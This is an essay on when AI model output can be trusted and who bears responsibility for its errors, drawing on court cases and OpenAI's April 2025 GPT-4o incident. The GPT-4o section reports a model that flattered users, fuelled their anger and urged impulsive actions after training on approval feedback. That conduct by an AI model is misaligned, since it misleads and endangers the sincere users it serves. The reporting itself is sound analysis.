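# Trusting an AI model or trusting the people who use it: who is responsible for trustworthiness over time

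## What it means to trust a model, and to hold someone responsible

An AI language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce text in response to instructions. Companies have built such models into search engines, customer service, office software and medical tools, and people act on their output. This raises the questions of when it is reasonable to trust the output enough to act on it, and who is responsible if doing so causes harm. Both are hard to answer, partly because several parties shape each output and none of them fully controls it.

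In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist asks the hospital's chatbot what dose of an antibiotic to give a patient whose kidneys work poorly. The chatbot's answer is too high, and the patient comes to harm.

The company that trained the model is the developer. EU law calls it the provider when it places the model or system on the market. The developer can measure how often the model gets doses wrong and can train it to refuse dosing questions, but it knows nothing about this patient. The hospital is the operator, which EU law usually calls the deployer. It chose the model, wrote the chatbot's standing instructions, and decided whether to connect it to the hospital's own dosing tables. The pharmacist is the user. She knows the latest blood results, may or may not have typed them in, and is the last person who could check the dose in a reference book before the drug goes to the ward.

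The three roles are a simplification. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) lists a longer chain, which includes the managers who vet a release and ends with the people a system makes determinations about. The patient, who never used the chatbot, belongs to this last group. One company can also hold two roles, as when a developer runs its own chatbot for the public.

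### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on a system's output without checking it. The pharmacist relies on the chatbot if she dispenses the dose it gives without checking it, whether because she trusts it or because eleven other patients are waiting. Trust is an attitude, and only one of several causes of reliance. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, or may use one she distrusts because her workload is heavy.

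Trustworthiness is how well a system or person actually does what someone relies on them for, whatever anyone believes. Either trust or trustworthiness can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, and would have stopped if they had known she was unqualified.

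Most philosophers think trust between people involves more than predicting that someone will perform well. A patient expects her doctor to be competent and also to act in her interest. If the doctor fails her through indifference, she feels betrayed, as she would not if a light bulb failed. Durán and Pozzi describe this common view of trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and the debate over trusting AI is mostly about what that factor is and whether software could have it.

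### Can anyone trust a model?

The sceptical argument goes roughly like this:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and to expect something further of them. Otherwise betrayal would make no more sense than disappointment with a car that won't start.
2. The further thing is a motive or a commitment. For the philosopher Karen Jones, the person who trusts expects the other to respond favourably to the thought that someone is counting on her. For Katherine Hawley, what matters is the other person's commitment.
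3. A model has neither. It has no awareness that anyone is counting on it, and nobody can sensibly blame it or demand its apology.
4. So people can rely on a model but cannot trust it. If there is trust anywhere in the arrangement, it runs to the people behind the model.

The ethicist Mark Ryan accepts the argument and concludes that people should either replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or stop using the phrase. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson adds a practical reason. She writes that "AI is not a thing to be trusted" and that if people talk as if it were, companies can blame the system's autonomy rather than themselves when something goes wrong.

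Durán and Pozzi sort the replies by which step they reject. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues reject the second. On their account, a physician who has watched a diagnostic system perform well and then stops monitoring it has moved from relying on the system to trusting it, and the system needs no motives for this. But this looks like plain reliance, since people rely on plenty of things they never monitor. Georg Starke and colleagues reject the third step and credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Their model is the Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door, and which therefore helps keep the house secure. Perhaps it does, but nobody blames a key, and agency too minimal to bear blame does not meet the second step's requirement. Philip Nickel keeps the moral expectation but places the obligation on a system's designers. A doctor who hands some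 of her discretion to a system may expect it to work as it ought to, and its designers are obliged to make sure it does. Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really talk of trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it.

Readers who go by ordinary speech find the sceptical argument too strict as an account of the word "trust", while most others find it about right. The more useful way for the pharmacist to object is to accept the argument and ask what follows from it.

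If trust in a model is really trust in its makers, the pharmacist needs their care and skill to make the figure on her screen reliable. Care and skill mostly do make a kettle reliable, because its designers specify each part. Developers train a language model rather than write its answers, and they have to test it to find out what tendencies it has acquired. Durán and Pozzi object to Sutrop that many AI systems learn and adapt, so it is unclear how far engineers can foresee behaviour that a user would experience as a breach of trust. The makers' good intentions therefore don't settle how the model will behave, and somebody has to examine the model itself.

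Lee and See found in their review that people base trust in a machine on three kinds of information: its performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They write that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. They had autopilots and plant controllers in mind. A trained model is much less certain to do what its designers intended, so evidence about its purpose is weak evidence about its performance, and vice versa.

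The sceptics and their critics disagree less than their slogans suggest, since the sceptics are right about whom one can hold to a promise and the critics are right about where to look for evidence. Both can accept trustworthiness in the thin sense of actual performance. Performance determines whether an output is likely to be correct, but some uses are wrong even when the output is correct. Durán and Pozzi mention a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from their facial features with 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced people on that basis would violate due process however accurate the network was.

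### Calibrated trust

Engineers who study how people work with machines had terms for misplaced trust long before chatbots. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three failures. "Misuse" meant relying on automation too much, "disuse" meant neglecting it (commonly after too many false alarms), and "abuse" meant automating a job without due regard for the effects on the people who remain in it. In discussions of AI, "misuse" usually has a different meaning, which is use that the developer or operator forbids or did not intend, such as asking a chatbot for help with a crime. The pharmacist who dispenses an unchecked dose has relied on the chatbot too much, which is misuse only in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. If the hospital brought in the chatbot and cut the time for checking, its part in this fits their definition of "abuse".

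Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness for the task at hand. Lee and See also say that trust has good *resolution* if large differences in capability produce similarly large differences in trust, and high *specificity* if it follows the capability of a particular function at a particular moment. If a pharmacist has one general opinion of the chatbot, good or bad, their trust has low specificity.

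General wariness is no substitute. Carson and colleagues' advice to approach generative AI with "hopeful skepticism" is sensible for a newcomer, but one experiment that Lee and See report counts against the idea that the least trusting user is the safest. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. This result comes from a single condition in which the machine's reliability stayed constant, and Lee and See offer only a tentative explanation, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

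Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, propose the trustworthiness assessment model, which separates *actual* trustworthiness from *perceived* trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which a system's characteristics meet a person's standards for a given task at a given time. It depends on her standards but not on her opinion of the system. A novice might reasonably accept a diagnostic tool that is right 85% of the time, because it beats his own judgement, while an expert needs 95%. A tool's trustworthiness can also differ between people who share a standard. If a light-skinned person and a dark-skinned person both want a skin-cancer classifier to be right 90% of the time, and it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark, it is trustworthy only for the light-skinned person.

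People infer trustworthiness from cues rather than observing it directly, and the inference can fail in four ways. The cue may be irrelevant, as a polished interface or a famous logo often is. A relevant cue may be unavailable, as when the pharmacist has no access to a log of the chatbot's past dosing errors. She may fail to notice an available cue, such as a warning behind a faint link. Or she may notice it but weigh it badly, as lay people tend to do by giving a few personal experiences more weight than large-scale tests.

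Many cues about a system's trustworthiness come from other people. A designer publishes accuracy figures, a certifier issues a label, an executive praises the product, or a colleague says it works for her. Each has judged the system by their own standards, and Schlicker and colleagues warn that people who read a "trustworthy AI" label may wrongly assume it reflects the standards they would use themselves. Cues also become outdated, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest expiry dates for performance figures. This idea has some merit where a developer can replace the model without changing the interface and leave users unable to understand why the same question now gets a different answer (a problem called update opacity).

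The framework is theoretical, and its proponents leave it to experiments to show how people combine cues. Whatever those experiments find, the framework's distinction between *justified* and *accurate* assessments matters for blame. An assessment can be justified because the person made proper use of every cue she had, yet inaccurate because the cue that would have warned her was missing. A pharmacist in that position has badly calibrated trust but has done nothing wrong.

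### When checking pays

Calibrating trust takes effort, and simple arithmetic shows where it matters. Suppose a wrong dose means a loss of 500, in whatever unit, and looking up the dose means a loss of 6 but catches every error. If the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, relying on it carries an expected loss of 0.01 × 500 = 5 per question, so relying on it is better than checking. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss is 10, and checking is better. The two options are equal at an error rate of 6 ÷ 500, or 1.2%.

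Both answers look identical on the screen, and a chatbot that is right 98% of the time will feel much like one that is right 99% of the time, but mistaking one for the other still does harm. A pharmacist who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 2% will rely on the chatbot and lose 4 more per question than if she had checked. If she makes the opposite mistake, she will check its answers and lose 1 more per question than if she had relied on it. With these numbers, overtrust does four times as much damage as distrust, but with other numbers distrust could do more.

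Whether checking is worthwhile depends as much on the stakes as on the error rate. If a wrong dose costs 5,000, checking is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 0.12%. The decision also depends on how many errors the check catches. Suppose a wrong dose costs 500, the error rate is 2%, and the lookup catches only half the errors. Checking then costs 6 and leaves an expected loss of 5, for a total of 11, compared with 10 without checking.

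An average error rate can also hide which answers are worth checking. Suppose that of every 100 questions, 90 concern adults, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10 concern children, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%, so under a rule based on the average, we would rely on the model for all of them. Relying on every answer costs 500 per hundred questions, and checking every answer costs 600. Checking only the children's doses costs 285: 60 for the lookups and 225 in expected errors on the adults' doses. This example illustrates what Lee and See call specificity, and it is a reason to assess particular uses of a model as well as the model as a whole.

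The sums don't show who bears each loss. The 6 for checking falls on the pharmacist, in minutes she may not have. The 500 for an error falls first on the patient, and then perhaps on the hospital or its insurer. Someone who has to do the checking but suffers little from an error has a reason to check too seldom, and the usual remedy is to make somebody responsible.

### Four senses of responsibility

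"Who was responsible for the overdose?" can mean at least four things.

Asking who is responsible can mean asking who or what *caused* the harm. There are usually several causes. The model produced a wrong figure, the hospital had not connected the dosing tables, and the pharmacist did not look up the dose. If any one of these had been different, the patient might not have been harmed. Calling a model a cause in this sense does not imply guilt, just as it would not for a cracked pipe. Carson and colleagues distinguish harms in which AI amplifies human motives, such as political propaganda, from harms that arise in the generative process itself, such as invented legal citations. The distinction is useful for tracing causes, but it does not sort cases cleanly, since an invented citation reaches a court only because a lawyer files it.

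Asking who is responsible can mean asking who had a duty to prevent the harm. Duties exist before anything goes wrong, and several people can have them at once. For example, the developer has a duty to test the model and disclose known weaknesses, the hospital to decide which questions the chatbot should handle, and the pharmacist to verify a dose that looks odd. Someone who never touched the system can also have a duty, such as a manager who should have read the incident reports.

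Asking who is responsible can mean asking who is *blameworthy*. A person is normally blameworthy only if they could have foreseen the harm and acted differently. A colleague who ignored a clear warning is therefore to blame, but the pharmacist whose trust was justified but inaccurate is not. Sometimes nobody seems to meet these conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Finally, it can be about who is *liable*, meaning who has a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. The person to blame is often liable, but someone can be liable without being to blame. Many legal systems make an employer pay for an employee's careless mistake, so the hospital might owe the patient money even if its managers did everything well. Conversely, a pharmacist who knowingly skips a required check deserves blame even if, by luck, no patient is injured and there is no one to compensate.

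People may see their own responsibility differently when they delegate to a machine rather than a person. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' trust was more closely related to their decision to delegate when they thought they were dealing with a machine. One proposed explanation is that people feel they keep ultimate responsibility when they delegate to a machine but share it when they delegate to a person. The experiment did not establish this explanation, and a plant controller is very different from a chatbot that answers in fluent prose.

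Carson and colleagues complain that AI companies market their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for their failures. A developer that adds a line under the chatbot's answer telling users to verify it is trying to make the pharmacist responsible for checking, and perhaps liable for errors. The line doesn't change what caused the overdose. Whether it shifts any blame to the pharmacist depends on whether she had a real chance to check, and she may not have had one if the hospital bought the chatbot precisely to save the 6 per question.

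## False answers: the German ruling on Google's AI summaries

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop spreading the false claim that two Munich publishers were running scams. Nobody at Google had set out to make the claim. It appeared in an AI Overview, the summary that a language model writes above the ordinary links on Google's search page. Google both develops the model and operates the search service, so no second company could be blamed. The parties disagreed about whether the words were Google's own and whether readers should have checked them.

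### What the summary contained

The larger plaintiff is a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The smaller is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, a search for the shop's name and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The summary then listed features of the alleged scam, including subscription traps, and gave advice on what to do about it. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" to people who typed in the shop's name.

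The model had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the German book trade association swore an affidavit that the publishers had no connection with the companies named in the summary, and that Google offered no substantial argument against it.

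The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, and Google argued that this settled the matter. The court disagreed, because Google had given no binding undertaking and nothing reliably prevented the algorithms from producing the claims again. Google therefore could not be sure, as a newspaper can when it withdraws a sentence, that it would not publish the claims again.

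### Whose statement was it?

Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. German law distinguishes a *direct interferer*, who infringes someone's rights by their own conduct, from an *indirect interferer*, who contributes to someone else's infringement. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice classified search engines as indirect interferers. A search engine that links to a defamatory page has to act only after someone points out an infringement that is obvious at first glance, because no one could run a search engine if they had to vet every page first. Google argued that its summaries should be treated the same way because the information came from other people's websites.

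The Munich judges instead classed Google as a direct interferer. They noted that the summary answered the question in its own words, used headings found on none of the linked pages and, "above all", contained claims that appeared on none of those pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges also reasoned that people can manage without AI summaries, unlike search engines, without which the internet would be unusable. If Google were not answerable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the websites had never accused them of anything.

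The argument that the claims were invented seems the strongest, and the argument that the publishers had nobody else to sue depends on it. Suppose a website had called Verlagshaus24 a scam and the model had summarised the page faithfully. The publishers could then have sued the website, and Google could truthfully have said that it was passing on what someone else had written. The only grounds for treating the statement as Google's own would be the new wording and the headings. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, questions whether that should be enough, given that search engines have always used automated processes to rank and arrange information.

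A Berlin ruling four days later fits the narrower reading. The owner of some perfume brands objected to AI summaries that named its perfumes and pointed shoppers to cheaper "scent twins". The Regional Court of Berlin II held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison by another law firm, treats the two rulings as compatible because the Berlin summaries mostly kept to what the search results contained and linked each statement to its source. Trademark law applies a different test from defamation law, so the Berlin ruling supports the narrower reading only weakly.

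The Munich judges left open whether Google must examine a summary before anyone complains about it, because the publishers had complained twice. They thought a duty that begins with a complaint might be worth considering, but they refused to limit Google's duty to obvious infringements. Grünecker suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than the ruling on authorship, because it would oblige them to investigate complaints that they can now set aside.

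The judges also had to decide how much protection the summary deserved as free speech. They classed the line about "dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is badly reasoned. But they gave this opinion little weight, partly because it rested on the false connection with other companies and partly because it came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. It is consistent to hold Google responsible for words that express nobody's conviction if responsibility comes from offering and controlling a system, whether or not anyone believes what it produces. Sceptics about trust in AI likewise focus on the people behind the model rather than the model itself.

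The ruling is an interim injunction that carries fines of up to €250,000 per breach but awards no compensation. Two of the publishers' complaints failed. One concerned a sentence that neither summary contained, and the other concerned a claim about a debt collector that the judges thought too mild to shift the burden of proof to Google. On 12 June Google told Reuters that it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). Interim injunctions can't be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so that court could rule on the question only in ordinary proceedings.

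### "Users can check"

Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The Munich Regional Court I held Google liable even assuming both points were true. German press law recognises the "front-page reader", who sees a headline and never opens the paper. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside would correct the impression. The judges found that the AI summary was just as self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone opened every link.

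A simpler reply is that the publishers weren't the users. If a reader doesn't check a summary that falsely calls a shop a scam, the shop loses the sale, much as the patient would suffer if the pharmacist didn't check the dose.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the person who relied on the answer did bear the loss. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out such refunds after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected what it described as the airline's suggestion,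 in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, but the tribunal said the airline had not explained why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, generalises from cases like this one. He argues that a company that would be liable for a human writer or doctor should also be liable for an AI system doing the same work, because otherwise it could avoid both wages and liability by replacing people with AI.

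*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) reached the opposite result. Mark Walters presents a radio programme about gun rights in the United States. Frederick Riehl, who edits a website on the same subject, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. When he tried again, it invented a complaint accusing Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl had material about the real lawsuit, found within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, and published nothing.

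A Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds, each sufficient on its own. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, its message about the link and what Riehl already knew. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence. Nor had he shown "actual malice", which he had to do as a public figure and which means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

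### Why the results differ

The facts of the three cases explain more about when warnings protect a developer than the country does. Riehl was the only person who read the false statement about Walters, and he didn't believe it. Moffatt believed the chatbot and paid for his flight on that basis. The Munich summary was available to anyone who followed Google's suggestion to search for the shop's name with the word "scam", and nobody could count how many of them believed it.

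The legal tests also differ. The publishers wanted Google to stop, and a claim of that kind under section 1004 of the German Civil Code does not depend on fault, as the court states explicitly in the German text of its judgment, LG München I (2026). Google's care in building the system was therefore no defence. Moffatt wanted money, and had to show that the airline had been careless and that he had reasonably relied on what it told him. Walters also wanted money, and as a public figure he faced a heavier burden under American law.

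OpenAI's warnings counted in its favour as evidence both of how a reader would take the output and of reasonable care. But the reader who saw them was already suspicious. A better test of such warnings would involve a reader who believed the output and a plaintiff who lost business because of it. A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may provide that test. The company sued Google in March 2025 over statements about an attorney general's lawsuit that did not exist, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026).

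### What the terms of service can do

Developers also put their warnings in contracts. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 sets of terms and policies from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by subject. The terms commonly gave the user whatever rights the provider had in the output and made the user responsible for whether it was correct and lawful.

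OpenAI requires users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic tells consumers in capital letters that use of its service is "solely at your own risk", and limits its total liability to what the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. GitHub makes Copilot users responsible for ensuring that the tool's suggestions don't infringe anyone's rights. Treude sampled only coding tools and did not examine whether courts would enforce the clauses.

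Terms like these can divide a loss between a company and its customer, but they don't bind outsiders such as the Munich publishers, who had agreed to nothing. In the Georgia case, Walters was also suing as an outsider, so OpenAI's terms mattered as evidence of how Riehl would have understood the output. Some providers get round this with an indemnity. Replit's users promise to cover any loss the company incurs through their use of its platform, so if an outsider sues Replit over a customer's program, Replit can try to recover its losses from the customer.

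This arrangement is tolerable for a professional programmer, because she can read and test the code before anyone else depends on it, but less so if she doesn't know about it. Treude found that developers rarely see reminders of these duties in the tools themselves, and many will have seen them only when they opened an account. OpenAI's terms for business customers are more carefully written. The company promises to cover some claims arising from output unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, and a customer can at least tell whether it has switched a filter off.

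### Do people check?

The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) has the best-known figures on this. It analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to these pages, and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

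Google objected that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative. The comparison between 8% and 15% does need caution, because summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than for others, and people may click less on those anyway. The 1% figure involves no such comparison, but it doesn't show that the other 99% were careless. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg has no reason to open the linked websites, and some users will have recognised the answer as right. Still, users almost never follow the links, which is a problem for a legal defence that relies on them to do so.

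Following the links might not help users much. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports an analysis by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times. With Google's Gemini 3 model, 91% of the summaries were correct, but the linked sources failed to support 56% of the correct ones. Out of 100 summaries, about 40 were correct and supported, 51 were correct but unsupported, and 9 were wrong. A user who rejected every summary that the links didn't support would reject 51 correct answers to avoid at most 9 wrong ones.

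An error rate of nine in a hundred is low for one user, but at Google's scale it produces a large number of false summaries. Schneier uses a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year to calculate 16,000 false summaries every second. That figure assumes every search produces a summary. If only 18% do, as in Pew's sample, it would be just under 3,000. Most of those errors are harmless, as Schneier says, but some will be defamatory.

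### When it is fair to ask

The person told to check an automated system's output can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human closest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over the system, and so protect the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had done most of the flying and then returned control at a dangerous moment.

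Google's defence would have shifted responsibility towards the summaries' readers, who had no part in writing them and often couldn't have confirmed them from the links. Nobody sued these readers, so they were not a crumple zone in the full sense.

Even so, asking users to verify an answer is often fair. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had better information available. A lawyer who files an invented citation could have looked it up, and her client pays her partly to do that. In cases like these, the user has a reason to doubt the answer and a way to check it without relying on the system. Moffatt had a link but no reason to doubt the chatbot, which Air Canada had put on its website so that customers could get answers there. When an error would harm someone other than the user, as in Munich, a careless user may deserve some of the blame, but that doesn't excuse the company.

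## A model that changed after release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

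GPT-4o's users were badly placed to check it. Readers of Google's summary about Verlagshaus24 could have looked up the shop, but someone whose chatbot has just praised a bad business plan has no single fact to look up and may be especially unlikely to suspect a problem. Users also didn't know that the model had changed. OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. Almost everything therefore depended on OpenAI's own checks.

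### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI makes a new version by taking a base model, training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training process scores them on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The model then becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well.

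The relative weights of quality and popularity can determine which answer wins. Suppose a hypothetical frank answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6 if quality counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4 if quality counts for 60%.

The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback.

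Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on sets of prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch reported that it felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model puts sincere users at risk.

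The user trial was also a weaker check than it sounds, because OpenAI's trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model partly on the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, however many people take part.

OpenAI relied on good metrics and released the update despite its testers' unease. It later described this decision as "the wrong call" and accepted that interpreting user feedback was its own responsibility. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, the company noticed a relevant cue but weighed it badly. That seems more blameworthy than missing the cue, although the testers' "slightly off" was a weak warning, and a company that stopped for every such remark might release very little.

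OpenAI committed to letting behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, block a launch even when nobody can measure them precisely and user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an early-testing phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Under these rules, OpenAI still decides whether its own model is fit to release. The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first account of the update "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

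### A lost ability or a changed habit?

Users had complained about silent changes before. In the summer of 2023, many believed that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, had become worse since its launch in March, and one study seemed to prove them right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions on several tasks. Deciding whether a number is prime drew the most attention. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the study's first edition, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

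Every number in that test was prime. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), a model that always answers "prime" would therefore get full marks and one that always answers "composite" would get none, though neither can tell the two apart. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They interpreted this as a change in how GPT-4 tended to answer, with no loss of ability. They expect this pattern in general, because a model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training that the developer never repeats, while the cheaper fine-tuning that shapes its behaviour happens regularly.

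Chen and colleagues' revised edition uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June figure fits the criticism well, since that version labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite, and giving the same answer every time would score 50%. The March figure is harder to reconcile with the criticism, because 84% is far above that. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range. More than half of those are even, and the March version could identify even numbers.

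The June version of GPT-4 also did not follow the researchers' instruction to reason step by step. In March, that instruction had raised the model's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it made no real difference, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this but doubted that the reasoning had been genuine even in March, because the model would list the possible factors and then give a result without doing the divisions. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March answers by hand and judged the logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic errors.

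As Narayanan and Kapoor say, a user whose prompt has stopped working gets little comfort from learning that the model still has the ability but needs new wording to bring it out. An update can also help one user and hurt another. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same prime-number test over the same three months. Willison (2023) was sceptical that GPT-4 had got worse at all, but was bothered by building software on a platform that "changes in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months".

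### Update opacity

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley coined the term "update opacity" for cases in which even an expert cannot explain why a new version of a model answers the same question differently. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) treat it as a failure to get information to the people who need it. This can happen because nobody recorded what changed, or because the record is in a document that a doctor can't open during an emergency or in language that only an engineer would understand.

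Their main example is hypothetical software that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer her to a specialist centre, or monitor her. After eight months of use, the hospitals' scanners get new firmware, and the developer retrains the model to suit the new images. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer more than before. The doctors had learned when to rely on the old version, and some of what they learned is now wrong.

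Ferrario and Hatherley reject the three simplest policies. Telling doctors about every update would bury the important ones, telling them nothing would leave them relying on outdated experience, and a model that never changed would fit the new scanners badly. They propose that the developer settle on a list of measurements, such as accuracy, robustness and security, before the system goes into use. Results outside the system's approved limits would trigger a reassessment or a return to the old version (European law has a similar test for substantial modifications). For changes within the limits, the developer would calculate how far the measurements have moved since installation, and would have to tell users if that distance exceeds a threshold.

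Suppose the developer measures accuracy separately for patients under and over 75, with a minimum of 90% for each. At installation the figures are 94% and 93%, and after an update they are 97% and 91%. Both are still above the minimum, and if most patients are under 75, average accuracy has risen. The simplest measure of distance between the two versions adds the sizes of the changes, 3 + 2 = 5 points. If the threshold is 4, the doctors get a message. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner on the doctor's screen saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with one tap for details and a full log for auditors.

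The proposal is also meant to settle who is responsible for a mistake. For example, four days after an undisclosed update, a doctor might wrongly keep an elderly patient under observation instead of sending them to the specialist centre, and the patient might deteriorate. The developer could show that the software stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital could show that it trained its staff when the software arrived, but neither could show that the doctor knew about the change. Under the proposal, the developer would have had to disclose the change and the hospital would have had to acknowledge it. If the update fell below the threshold, there would be a record that the developer had classed it as unimportant.

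This would close a gap, but people often dismiss banners without reading them. A doctor who dismisses one at three in the morning would count as having acknowledged it, and could take the blame as Elish describes pilots doing. Still, Ferrario and Hatherley say that the message has to suit the doctor's role and the time she has, so it would be fair to ask whether she could have taken it in.

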